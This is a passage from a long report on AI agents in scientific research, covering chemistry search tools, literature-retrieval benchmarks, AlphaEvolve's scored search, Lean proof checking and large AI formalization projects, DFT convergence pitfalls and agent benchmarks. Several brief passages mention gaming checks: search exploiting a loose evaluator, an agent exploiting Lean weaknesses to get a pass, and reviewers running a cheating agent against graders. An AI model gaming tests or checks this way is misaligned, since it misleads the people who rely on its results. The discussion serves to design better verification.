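These figures are rough. Herb's will probably rise as publishers and authors release more of the 2024 papers. OpenAlex also puts computer science and engineering under physical sciences, so the 38% is not a figure for physics or chemistry. Elsevier, in *Open access insights on disciplinary and global growth*, estimated only 39% for the life sciences in 2023. France's overall share appeared to fall to 62% in the next edition, but the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, in *Le Baromètre français de la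 Science Ouverte 2025* (2026), attributes this to a change in the underlying data and sees a plateau since 2022.

For chemistry alone, *Growing Open Access in Chemistry* (ACS Publications, 2026) counts 15,879 open articles in 2023 and 22,932 in 2025, an increase of 44%. These are articles from the American Chemical Society, one of the field's main publishers. The share of its articles that are open can't be calculated without the total number.

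Paywalls limit how much of a paper an agent can read. OpenScholar, for example, adds the full text to its candidates if a web search finds an open paper, and otherwise adds only the abstract. An abstract may establish that a catalyst exists, but it often leaves out the electrolyte, the voltage and the failed attempts, which a chemist needs to repeat the work. A university subscription solves only part of the problem, because many licences restrict automated downloading.

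Some of the missing information appears only outside the journal article. Companies often disclose new compounds in patents, and chemists put many of their procedures and spectra in supplementary files. None of the search tests described here measures whether agents can find information in either source, so there is little evidence of how well they do it.

### Molecules, spectra and measurements

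The painkiller acetaminophen is also called paracetamol and, in systematic chemical naming, N-(4-hydroxyphenyl)acetamide. In SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text, it can be written CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1. A keyword search for one of these misses papers that use only the others. Embedding search ought to help, but embedding models first split words into pieces called tokens. *ChEmbed* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2025) shows that a standard tokenizer splits "acetaminophen" into ace/tam/ino/ph/en, which hides the chemically meaningful part "amino".

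Chemists can avoid the problem of names by searching by structure. They draw a molecule, or a fragment such as a particular ring, and a database returns every compound that contains it. Reaxys and SciFinder hold curated records of substances and reactions, while PubChem and ChEMBL are open databases of molecules and their biological activity. An agent that can search only text cannot run a structure search to answer a question such as "has anyone made a compound with this ring system?"

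Results often appear in figures and tables, which are hard to search even in computer science. Wei and colleagues found queries about experimental results and tables particularly difficult. Shorten and colleagues, who work for the search company Weaviate, compared searching the transcribed text of pages with searching images of them, using 180 questions and 3,230 pages of papers about information retrieval. The right page came first for 46% of questions with text and 43% with images. Each method succeeded on questions where the other failed, and combining them raised the figure to 49%. These papers contain charts and diagrams of software, so the experiment doesn't test reading spectra, which an agent in chemistry would have to do. The position and shape of each peak in a spectrum carry information that the caption may omit.

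Physicists, chemists and biologists also need to get from a paper to the data behind it, such as a crystal structure, a gene sequence or a table of measured energies. *PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 784 questions built from AI papers. The best agent tested got 38.78% right, against 83.5% for doctoral-level experts on a subset of the questions. Some questions require the agent to query a database, but it holds the titles, abstracts and links of conference papers rather than the data behind them. To look up a protein or an alloy, an agent has to deal with identifiers, units and measurement conditions, and two entries for the same material may disagree because the samples were at different temperatures.

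### Two search tools for chemistry

Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, some of whom work for the chemical company BASF, tried to fix the embeddings. They collected passages from PubChem, open chemistry papers and the preprint server ChemRxiv, and used language models to write a question for most of the passages. They then trained a general embedding model on about 1.7 million question-passage pairs, and in some versions added 900 chemical tokens to its vocabulary.

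They tested the result, ChEmbed, with 5,000 machine-written questions and 69,457 ChemRxiv paragraphs that it had not seen in training. Each question has one designated paragraph. A model scores 1 if that paragraph comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if outside the top ten. The original model averaged 0.781 and ChEmbed averaged 0.882. A general model with 55 times as many parameters scored 0.846, so training on text from the field helped more than size here. The new vocabulary contributed almost nothing on this test, since a version with the standard tokenizer scored 0.879.

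A chemist reviewed 50 of the test cases and found a strongly relevant paragraph other than the designated one in 32 of them. In half of the 50, the designated paragraph was missing from ChEmbed's top ten, so the proportion over the whole test is probably different. Still, the score evidently counts some good results as failures. The gain may also come partly from the style of the questions, because language models wrote them for both training and testing. On general search tasks outside chemistry, the score fell from 0.544 to 0.475, so someone building one search engine for all of science can't simply swap ChEmbed in.

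AskChem searches individual findings from chemistry papers. Yan and colleagues used language models to break 147,000 papers into 2.4 million claims, each recording a single finding with the paper's identifier (its DOI) and a quotation or a pointer to the evidence. A search for catalysts that make carbon monoxide, for example, can return the finding that one reached an efficiency of 98%, along with its source. The collection still depends mostly on text that is free to read. Yan and colleagues say that it covers only a fraction of chemistry and that claims taken from abstracts are shallower than those from full papers.

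The test put 30 chemistry questions to GPT-5.5, with and without AskChem, and to three rival search systems. Without any search, 88.3% of the DOIs that the model cited existed. With AskChem, all of them did, and one rival, Paperclip, also reached 100%. This is a sound comparison of whether the DOIs exist, because a program looked up every one in the same public register, but a real DOI doesn't prove that the paper supports the sentence that cites it.

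The comparison of relevance is much weaker, because the model judge that graded each cited source from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (directly relevant) received different evidence for different systems. It received extracted claims for AskChem, but titles and abstracts of the cited papers for the rivals. For example, AskChem and a rival might cite the same paper, which reports a catalyst's efficiency only in a table. If AskChem has extracted that number, the judge receives a direct answer and may award a 3. For the rival, it receives an abstract about the catalyst's structure and may award a 1. The gap should be smaller when the claim comes from the abstract, but for AskChem the judge still receives a single sentence that the search selected because it matched the question.

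AskChem averaged 2.15 under this procedure, and the agent from Edison Scientific, a relative of PaperQA, averaged 2.07. The unequal evidence could account for all of this 0.08 lead. Edison's agent was slightly ahead in the share of sources graded 2 or higher, by 89.7% to 86.6%, and its answers contained about five times as many numbers with a citation in the same sentence. Yan and colleagues checked the judge against 100 labels from a chemist and found 93% agreement, but this doesn't make the comparison fair if the judge is given different material for each system. They could repeat the grading with the same abstracts, or the same full papers, for every system. They did not measure recall, so the test cannot show how many of the known catalysts AskChem missed.

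### A test across 38 disciplines

In *Towards Recursive Self-Evolving Agentic Literature Retrieval*, Du, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured recall with PaSaMaster-Bench, a set of 244 tasks in 38 disciplines. For each task, experts wrote a detailed request, turned it into a checklist of conditions, gathered candidate papers through several search channels and marked every candidate against the checklist. A paper counts only if it meets all the conditions. Systems return up to 20 papers, and Du and colleagues also counted the results that matched no real publication or had wrong details.

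| System | Recall@20 | Precision@20 | F1 | Faulty sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0% |
| OpenScholar | 11.7% | 8.5% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 with search tools | 25.3% | 16.8% | 16.7% | 5.7% |
| Google Scholar Labs | 29.0% | 18.8% | 18.9% | 0% |
| PaSaMaster | 33.2% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 0% |

PaSaMaster, the best system in the table, comes from the same team as the benchmark. It searches in rounds and uses the papers from one round to decide what to look for in the next. Google Scholar's score is probably a poor measure of how useful it is to a scientist, who would break such a request into keywords and try several. The candidate lists also affect the scores, because a suitable paper that none of the experts' search channels turned up counts as a mistake for the system that finds it.

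Even with these reservations, the best system missed two-thirds of the papers on average. Stronger language models released since then may do better. But if an agent with this level of recall reports that nobody has tried an experiment, a scientist should keep looking.

The benchmark is less useful for comparing chemistry with physics or biology, since it has only about six tasks per discipline. Its discipline labels also make it look somewhat broader than it is. In the example Du and colleagues use to explain it, the task is to find studies of federated learning (training a shared AI model without pooling the data) on medical images from several hospitals, which is a machine-learning question in a medical setting. Because every correct answer is a paper, a system could get full marks on all 244 tasks without being able to search for a molecule by its structure or read a spectrum.

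## Mathematics: proof checkers and scored search

An agent's research results have to be checked, and mathematics already has many of the tools for doing so. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that a candidate solution in mathematics takes almost no effort to check, and that programs which propose and grade candidates in bulk have made progress on decades-old problems.

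### Three kinds of mathematical code

The kissing problem is to find the most spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is six in two dimensions and 12 in three, but it is unknown in most higher dimensions.

A numerical program could start with spheres in random positions and push them apart until the overlaps nearly vanish. Its results are approximate decimals, and they can be misleading for the same reasons as those of an Ising simulation, for example because the program stopped too early. SciCode includes some numerical mathematics of this kind.

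A search program looks for an exact object, in this case a list of positions that meets every condition. A second, much shorter program can check the list, so nobody has to trust the program that found it.

Neither kind can show that a thirteenth sphere never fits in three dimensions, since a million failed attempts don't rule out a successful one. Showing that requires a proof. A formal proof is written as code, in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

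### Scored search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, automates the search for better programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator that runs any candidate program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve puts some earlier programs from a database into a prompt with their scores, a language model proposes changes, and the evaluator scores the new version. Good versions go into the database as starting points for further changes, along with some weaker but unusual ones that keep the search from settling too early on a single idea. The search can work even if most of the language model's proposals are bad, because the evaluator gives those low scores.

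For the kissing problem, the score is the number of spheres in a valid arrangement, so the evaluator has to check that each arrangement is valid. Suppose every sphere has radius 1 and the central one is centred at the origin. A sphere that touches it has its centre at distance 2 from the origin. Two such spheres don't overlap if their centres are at least 2 apart, or equivalently, if the directions to their centres differ by at least 60°.

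Rounding makes this awkward to check, because most points at distance exactly 2 have coordinates that a computer can't store exactly. AlphaEvolve's arrangement avoids the problem by using whole-number coordinates and ignoring the distance of 2 at first. The list has to satisfy one condition: the smallest distance between any two points must be at least as large as the largest distance of any point from the origin. To see why this is enough, take two points x and y, with y no farther from the origin than x. The condition gives

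|x − y|² ≥ |x|².

Expanding the left side gives |x|² − 2x·y + |y|² ≥ |x|², so 2x·y ≤ |y|² ≤ |x||y|. The cosine of the angle between x and y, x·y/(|x||y|), is therefore at most 1/2, so the angle is at least 60°. Rescaling each point to distance 2 from the origin gives the real arrangement.

In three dimensions, 12 points have one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1. Each has a squared distance of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 from the origin. The difference between (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) is (0, 1, −1), which also has squared length 2, and no pair is closer. The list passes because the smallest squared distance between points is at least as large as their squared distance from the origin. Adding (1, 1, 1) as a thirteenth point makes the list fail, because that point is only 1 away from (1, 1, 0).

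In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593 points, one more than the previous record. The same check covers 593 lengths and 175,528 pairs, which a laptop can easily handle. It proves that at least 593 spheres fit, but not that 593 is the maximum. The best upper limit that mathematicians had proved by then was 868. The record dates from May 2025 and may well have been beaten since, because any longer list that passes the check replaces it.

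Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. These are real mathematical results, but people chose the problems and wrote the evaluators. The method also depends on the evaluator having no loopholes. If the kissing number check had allowed spheres to overlap by one part in a million, a long search would probably have found arrangements with overlaps just under that limit. The same method works for scientific software when someone can write a score that is equally hard to cheat.

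### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, and the software that checks it. A user begins with a formal statement, such as

theorem no_root : ¬ ∃ q : ℚ, q * q = 2

which says that there is no (¬ ∃) rational number q whose square is 2. The proof follows as code. Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as an object of that type. In ordinary programming, a function that promises a whole number must not return a piece of text. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" must be a pair that holds a proof of p and a proof of q, and anything else is an error.

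In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman shows the start of a proof of the same fact. The proof takes the numerator and denominator of q, then tries to show that they have no common factor, and Lean marks that line as an error. Most human readers would accept the step because q is in lowest terms, but Lean rejects it until the code proves it.

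Users rarely write out every logical step. They call tactics, which are programs that find the steps and assemble them. A tactic can be long and full of mistakes without getting an invalid proof accepted, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. Users also build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, so they don't have to define basic concepts such as fractions for each project.

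The kernel's checks also help an agent while it works. Anthropic reports that its model Claude seems to use partly finished Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations.

### What a passing proof guarantees

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses. The kernel cannot check whether the statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

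A small error in a formal statement can change its meaning. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that leaves out "positive" is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. People would notice this error because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes the theorem easy to prove is worse. If the author accidentally requires n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no such n exists, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

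Formalizing a theorem's statement is separate work from formalizing its proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) formally states the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is about 15,000 pages long, without proving it. Van Doorn still had to define the groups on the list, including 26 exceptional ones, and a wrong symbol in one of those definitions could turn the statement into a claim about a different group. To leave out the proofs, he added an axiom from which any statement follows. Lean would accept a proof of anything in a file with such an axiom, so readers need to check a proof's axioms as well as its statement.

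*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a joke proof based on a mismatch in Lean. For one text-handling function, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled program gave a non-empty one. The company derived a contradiction from this mismatch and used it to write a very short "proof" of the theorem. The proof relied on an option that trusts compiled code, not on a fault in the kernel, and the option appeared in Lean's list of axioms as an extra entry beside the usual three. Lean's developers corrected the mismatch within five days.

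Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, mentions an earlier soundness bug in the kernel, which is the kind of bug that could let a false proof through. Separate checkers written by other people reduce this risk. The post recommends further tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by an AI, because an agent under pressure to get a pass may exploit a weakness. Its main example is the set of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% came with some Lean code, but nobody had yet run those tests on it systematically. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error.

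Friedman argues that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. He is right that Lean's acceptance doesn't show the reader why the theorem is true. But Lean is a much better authority than most, because a sceptic can rerun the check on another kernel and needs to read only the statement, its definitions and the axioms.

Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that grading on formal proof benchmarks is provably correct, because a proof either compiles or doesn't. One of these benchmarks, miniF2F, consists of Olympiad-level problems that people have already stated in formal language. A high score is strong evidence that an agent can prove a given statement, but it doesn't show that the agent can translate a problem faithfully into formal language. Abram adds that an agent good at formal proof may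 still struggle to choose the right physical model.

### What it took to formalize known theorems

Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups both had human proofs long before 2026, and the agents' job was to formalize those proofs in Lean. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that 15 people in an earlier project took six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification. FormaTheoria, an AI workflow from a team led by Tsinghua University, formalized that theorem and three others in about seven months.

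| Project | Who did the work | Time | Lean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormaTheoria, four theorems | AI workflow, with people ruling on doubtful cases | about 7 months | 994,000 lines |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens of Claude agents, with occasional instructions from one researcher | 11 days | 13 million lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff | 24 days | 43.1 million lines |

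Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, helped build. It keeps a graph of how theorem statements depend on one another, and an agent can use a statement while another agent is still working on its proof. Prove2Me also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation, and describes each statement in plain language so that agents can find and reuse it. The harness evidently mattered a great deal, but Anthropic didn't run a controlled comparison, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

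Agents working this way can waste days on a false statement. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked each statement before work on it began, and they caught several false ones early. People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal. Two external checkers examined the result, and one confirmed that the goal matched Mathlib's statement of the theorem. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, but a reader who only wants to know whether Fermat was right doesn't have to check that each one matches its label. If a theorem differs from the famous result it is named after, the conclusion still holds as long as the kernel accepts the whole proof.

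The run produced about six billion output tokens. Anthropic gives no price, but at an illustrative $25 per million tokens, the output would cost $150,000, and the text the agents read would cost extra. Smaller projects are already much cheaper. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions over three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

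The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's agents found many small errors in those articles and 34 more serious departures from the published record. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) explains that a key step in a 1986 argument fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that closed the gap.

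The proof checker confirmed the classification, but it also showed that one of the published arguments for it, which specialists had relied on for 40 years, was unsound.

### A new theorem with a Lean proof

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas have many more terms for larger tables, but a shortcut computes the determinant of an n × n table in roughly n³ steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about 8,000 steps for the determinant and a million for the permanent.

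Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications computes the permanent of an n × n matrix in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c(ln n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c, and OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power nᵏ, which equals exp(k ln n), because (ln n)^(4/3) and (ln n)^(5/4) grow faster than ln n. Both are still far below 2ⁿ.

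*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version has a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) puts OpenAI's Lean code at about 440,000 lines, and stresses that people still have to compare the formal theorem with the one in the paper. That comparison is harder than for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement depends on definitions of a circuit and its size. If the definition didn't let a circuit reuse intermediate results, for instance, the theorem would be true but weaker than Valiant's conjecture. Even so, Aaronson thinks the Lean versions certify correctness well beyond what journals normally demand.

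This proof could not have come from a library or a graph of known results, so it is much better evidence of research ability than the Fermat project, which better demonstrates that agents can organise a very large job.

### Solving problems and understanding them

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026) posted their declaration on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers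 rapidly will disrupt this process. They also complain of rushed announcements that don't credit earlier work.

More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by September 16, but Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, had not. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a lot from attempting problems, as he did when he tackled Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He disagrees about the goal. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding so that they can solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell this second group that their attitude is wrong.

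In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that no one person could grasp the classification of finite simple groups even before AI was involved. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but thinks the medallists criticize their own institutions too little. He says universities and journals have rewarded the number of papers for decades, so it is odd to blame machines for producing results efficiently.

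The formalization projects offer evidence for both sides. Fermat's theorem is now certified, but most of the 13 million lines of code are machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept or that mathematicians would want to teach from. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalize the same theorem, nevertheless told Anthropic that such code is now robust enough to build on. In the classification project, checking every step exposed a false argument and led to a new theorem, the kind of result the medallists hope work on a hard problem will produce.

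## Simulation software, data and computing for physics and chemistry

Agents in computational physics and chemistry need a larger environment than agents in mathematics because their results depend on more. Lean can check a proof with little more than the proof, the definitions and the axioms. A simulated energy depends on many things, including the program version, the approximations in the input files and the computing time available.

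### What the environment has to contain

Physicists and chemists usually run their main simulations with existing programs such as LAMMPS, which follows the motion of atoms, ORCA, which computes the electronic structure of molecules, and VASP, which does the same for crystals. An environment should fix the version of each program, because new defaults and bug fixes can change results. It also has to comply with licences. VASP requires a paid one, so a test's author can't simply include it in a public download. *Crucible* (2026), a benchmark for chemistry agents, uses packages such as PySCF and xTB, which anyone can install. Licensing is also a problem for the agents themselves. *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (Dral, Nawaz and Ullah, 2026) surveyed 61 agents for computational chemistry and found no licence for 27 of them. Seven of these have public code that people can read but may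 not reuse.

The codes also need scientific inputs. A basis set consists of the mathematical functions from which a program builds the electrons' waves. A pseudopotential stands in for an atom's nucleus and inner electrons, so that the program only has to treat the outer ones. A force field is a formula, with fitted parameters, for the forces between atoms, and people use one when a system is too large for quantum-mechanical calculations. Each is an approximation that works only within limits. Most protein force fields, for example, cannot describe a chemical bond breaking, but a program will usually run even if the force field is unsuitable.

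Data need units and a record of where they came from. In LAMMPS, a time step of 1 means one femtosecond in "real" units and one picosecond, a thousand times longer, in "metal" units. Confusing the two normally wrecks the simulation, so the error is easy to notice. It is harder to notice the error of subtracting two energies that different groups computed with different pseudopotentials, since each pseudopotential has its own zero of energy. Published papers often leave out the information an agent needs to avoid such errors. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), an attempt to recompute published results, notes that researchers rarely deposit the final positions of their atoms, so the agent had to start from standard crystal types and published dimensions.

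Large calculations run on shared clusters, where a job may wait for hours before it starts. The agent has to submit the job, save enough information to resume later, and tell whether a calculation is slow or has stopped working. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) instructs agents to expect long run times and not to keep checking. Dral and colleagues expect agents to make computing scarcer, because agents run more calculations than a person would and react to failed jobs faster, often by rerunning them with different settings.

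Finally, someone has to check that simulation results make physical sense. In a simulation of atoms isolated from their surroundings, the total energy should stay constant, and a steady drift suggests that the time step is too long. A thin gas should obey the ideal gas law. A result should also stop changing as the numerical settings become finer, which is called convergence. In the recomputation study, ordinary code tests for convergence, with thresholds of 5 meV and 0.5%, before the agent gives any input, and it rejects any proposal from the agent that would reduce the amount of computation.

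### An example: the energy of a crystal

The energy of a crystal determines which arrangement of its atoms is stable. Nearly all the difficulty in computing it comes from the electrons, because each one repels all the others. An exact description of N electrons is a function of 3N coordinates, far too much to store for more than a handful of them. Density functional theory (DFT) works instead with the electron density n(r), the number of electrons per unit volume at each point r, which has only three coordinates. In the usual form of the theory, the electrons' energy is

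E[n] = T[n] + ∫ v(r) n(r) dr + ½ ∬ n(r) n(r′)/|r − r′| dr dr′ + Eₓ[n].

T is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that do not interact but have the same density as the real ones. The second term is the attraction to the nuclei, where v is their electric potential, and the third is the average repulsion between the electrons. Eₓ, the exchange-correlation energy, contains everything else, such as the tendency of electrons to stay apart. Nobody knows its exact form, so the user has to choose an approximation.

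The program guesses an electron density, calculates the potential an electron would feel in it, and solves for the electrons in that potential. This gives a new density, and the program repeats the cycle until the density and energy almost stop changing. It then adds the repulsion between the nuclei, prints the total energy, and reports that the calculation has converged. Convergence means only that the density and energy almost stopped changing with the settings the program was given.

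Two of those settings, the cutoff energy and the grid of "k-points", matter in almost every calculation on a crystal. Programs often build the electrons' waves from plane waves, and the cutoff energy sets the shortest wavelength they can use. A low cutoff blurs sharp features of the electron density. Programs also have to average over the ways a wave can change from one repeating cell of the crystal to the next, and they sample these at the k-points. The following table uses invented numbers to illustrate the error in a metal's energy, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom.

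| Cutoff | 2×2×2 k-points | 4×4×4 | 8×8×8 | 12×12×12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 eV | −3 | +49 | +57 | +58 |
| 400 eV | −49 | +3 | +11 | +12 |
| 500 eV | −59 | −7 | +1 | +2 |
| 600 eV | −61 | −9 | −1 | 0 |

All 16 runs finish without an error message. If an agent keeps the 2×2×2 grid and raises the cutoff, the energy changes by 46 meV, then 10, then 2, so the agent concludes that the result has converged, although it is still wrong by 61 meV. Two crystal structures of the same substance often differ in energy by only a few tens of meV per atom. If the error differs between the structures, the agent may pick the wrong one as stable.

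The run that needs the least computation, at the top left, is off by only 3 meV because two large errors happen to cancel. A verifier with a tolerance of 5 meV would accept it. The same settings would probably fail on another crystal, so checking only the final energy doesn't show whether the agent knows how to choose them. A better test would require the whole table, or run the agent's settings on a second material.

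Greater accuracy also takes more computation. The finest grid has 216 times as many points as the coarsest, and doubling the cutoff multiplies the number of plane waves by about 2.8. The run at the bottom right could therefore take about 600 times as much computation as the one at the top left, although crystal symmetry usually reduces this factor.

Finer settings don't fix every error, because the cycle can also converge to the wrong state. In an example from Sotoudeh's (2026) *Detecting False Self-Consistency in Density-Functional Calculations*, VASP reported convergence to the same state of uranium dioxide whether the tolerance was 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁷ eV. Sotoudeh then restarted the calculation from that state with a method that searches directly for lower energies. The first step changed the energy by less than a millionth of an electronvolt, but within 11 steps the energy had begun to fall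 sharply, and it ended 1.46 eV lower. The original state was probably a point where the energy was level but not at a minimum. The band gap, the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current, rose from 0.56 to 3.08 eV, so the first result was wrong about the material's properties as well as its energy.

Of 339 DFT calculations on magnetic oxides that reported convergence, 57 (about 17%) fell in energy by more than the tolerance when restarted. Magnetic oxides are difficult to model, so this isn't an error rate for DFT in general. Cobalt oxide and iron oxide came out as metals, 0.8 to 0.9 eV above insulating states. An agent that compared these results with the known behaviour of the oxides would at least have reason to check them again. Finding a lower energy on restart proves that the first state was not the lowest, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it was. For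 uranium dioxide, a run from a random start reached a still lower energy.

Agreement between methods protects against bugs less than it seems to. When Sotoudeh deliberately put an old bug back into a different program, five energy-minimisation methods all gave the same wrong answer.

Benchmarks should therefore distinguish a finished run from a correct one. *LatticeMind* (2026) does this for DFT agents by separately recording, for each task, whether the expected files exist, whether every stage of the workflow is present and consistent, and whether the requested quantity falls within a set tolerance. The uranium dioxide run would pass the first check and could easily pass the second.

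### SimulCost: choosing settings on a budget

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can choose settings that make simulations accurate without using more computation than necessary. The simulators cover fluids, solids and plasmas. In each task, the language model chooses one setting, such as the grid spacing or the time step, while the others stay fixed, and must reach a required accuracy with the least computation. For 11 of the 12 simulators, Cao and colleagues count the arithmetic operations in the main steps, so the measure doesn't depend on the computer. They had to time the twelfth, a plasma code, and report it separately.

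With a single guess, the models reached the required accuracy in 45–62% of tasks, and in 34–50% at the strictest level. They did better with settings that most simulators share, such as spatial resolution, than with solver-specific ones, such as the tolerance at which the solver stops. With up to ten tries and feedback after each, success rose to 66–81%, but the models were then 1.5 to 2.7 times slower than a plain scan, which refines the setting step by step until the result stops changing.

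Because a scan is a loop of a few lines, Cao and colleagues recommend that a model run one instead of guessing, and an agent with a terminal could write the loop itself. Their results are better evidence of how well the models guess numerical values than of what a complete agent would achieve. They also show a weakness of pass@k, which ignores how much computing each attempt takes. If one simulation takes a day on a cluster, an agent that succeeds on the tenth attempt is much less useful than its pass@10 suggests.

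### Terminal-Bench-Science: researchers' own workflows

Terminal-Bench-Science tests agents on work that researchers have had to do. A Stanford-led group released the first version in August 2026. Terminal-Bench's *Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1* describes its 70 tasks, of which 17 are in the physical sciences, 19 in the life sciences, 17 in mathematics, nine in engineering and eight in the Earth sciences. In one chemistry task, the agent must extend the chemistry toolkit RDKit to generate three-dimensional shapes of a molecule that satisfy given distances and angles.

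The agent works in a terminal and produces files such as code, data or fitted values. Verifiers written for the task check those files in a separate environment. Before accepting a task, reviewers also look for shortcuts in the grading by running an agent that tries to cheat. Terminal-Bench's call for contributions rules out open-ended work such as forming hypotheses, because every task must have a checkable output.

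Researchers proposed 920 tasks, reviewers approved 464, and 70 reached the release. The organisers wanted the best models to solve 10–20% of the tasks at first and rejected tasks that those models could already solve easily. The scores at launch are therefore not an estimate of how much of a scientist's work an agent can do. The scores below are averages over each model's three attempts at every task. They come from a later leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page, which includes models released up to September 22, 2026.

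| Model | Harness | All 70 tasks | 17 physical-science tasks | Cost, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 68.1% | 58.8% | $4,997 |
| Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 63.3% | 60.8% | $4,874 |
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 40.0% | 37.3% | $6,250 |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.0% | 27.5% | $6,990 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 22.4% | 23.5% | $4,220 |
| Fable 5 | Claude Code | 21.4% | 17.6% | $14,180 |
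| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Codex | 15.7% | 27.5% | $386 |
| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build | 14.3% | 15.7% | $3,071 |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 7.1% | 11.8% | $1,520 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 3.3% | 0% | $383 |

Opus 5 had the best score at launch, and GPT-6 Astra, released six weeks later, more than doubled that score. Some of the jump may come from how the organisers chose the tasks. They used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to set the difficulty, so the tasks probably reflect those two models' weaknesses more than other models'. But Grok 4.7 also came out after the launch and solved only 14.3%, so a later release alone did not ensure a high score.

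Both leading models did worse in the physical sciences than overall. Their ranking there is weak evidence of which is better. Snorkel AI reports a margin of ±6.9 points for GPT-6 Astra, which is what 51 independent attempts would give. But the 51 attempts were three at each of 17 tasks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The physical sciences category also includes astronomy and chemistry, and You et al. count only five of the 70 tasks as physics.

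### Finished work and false claims of success

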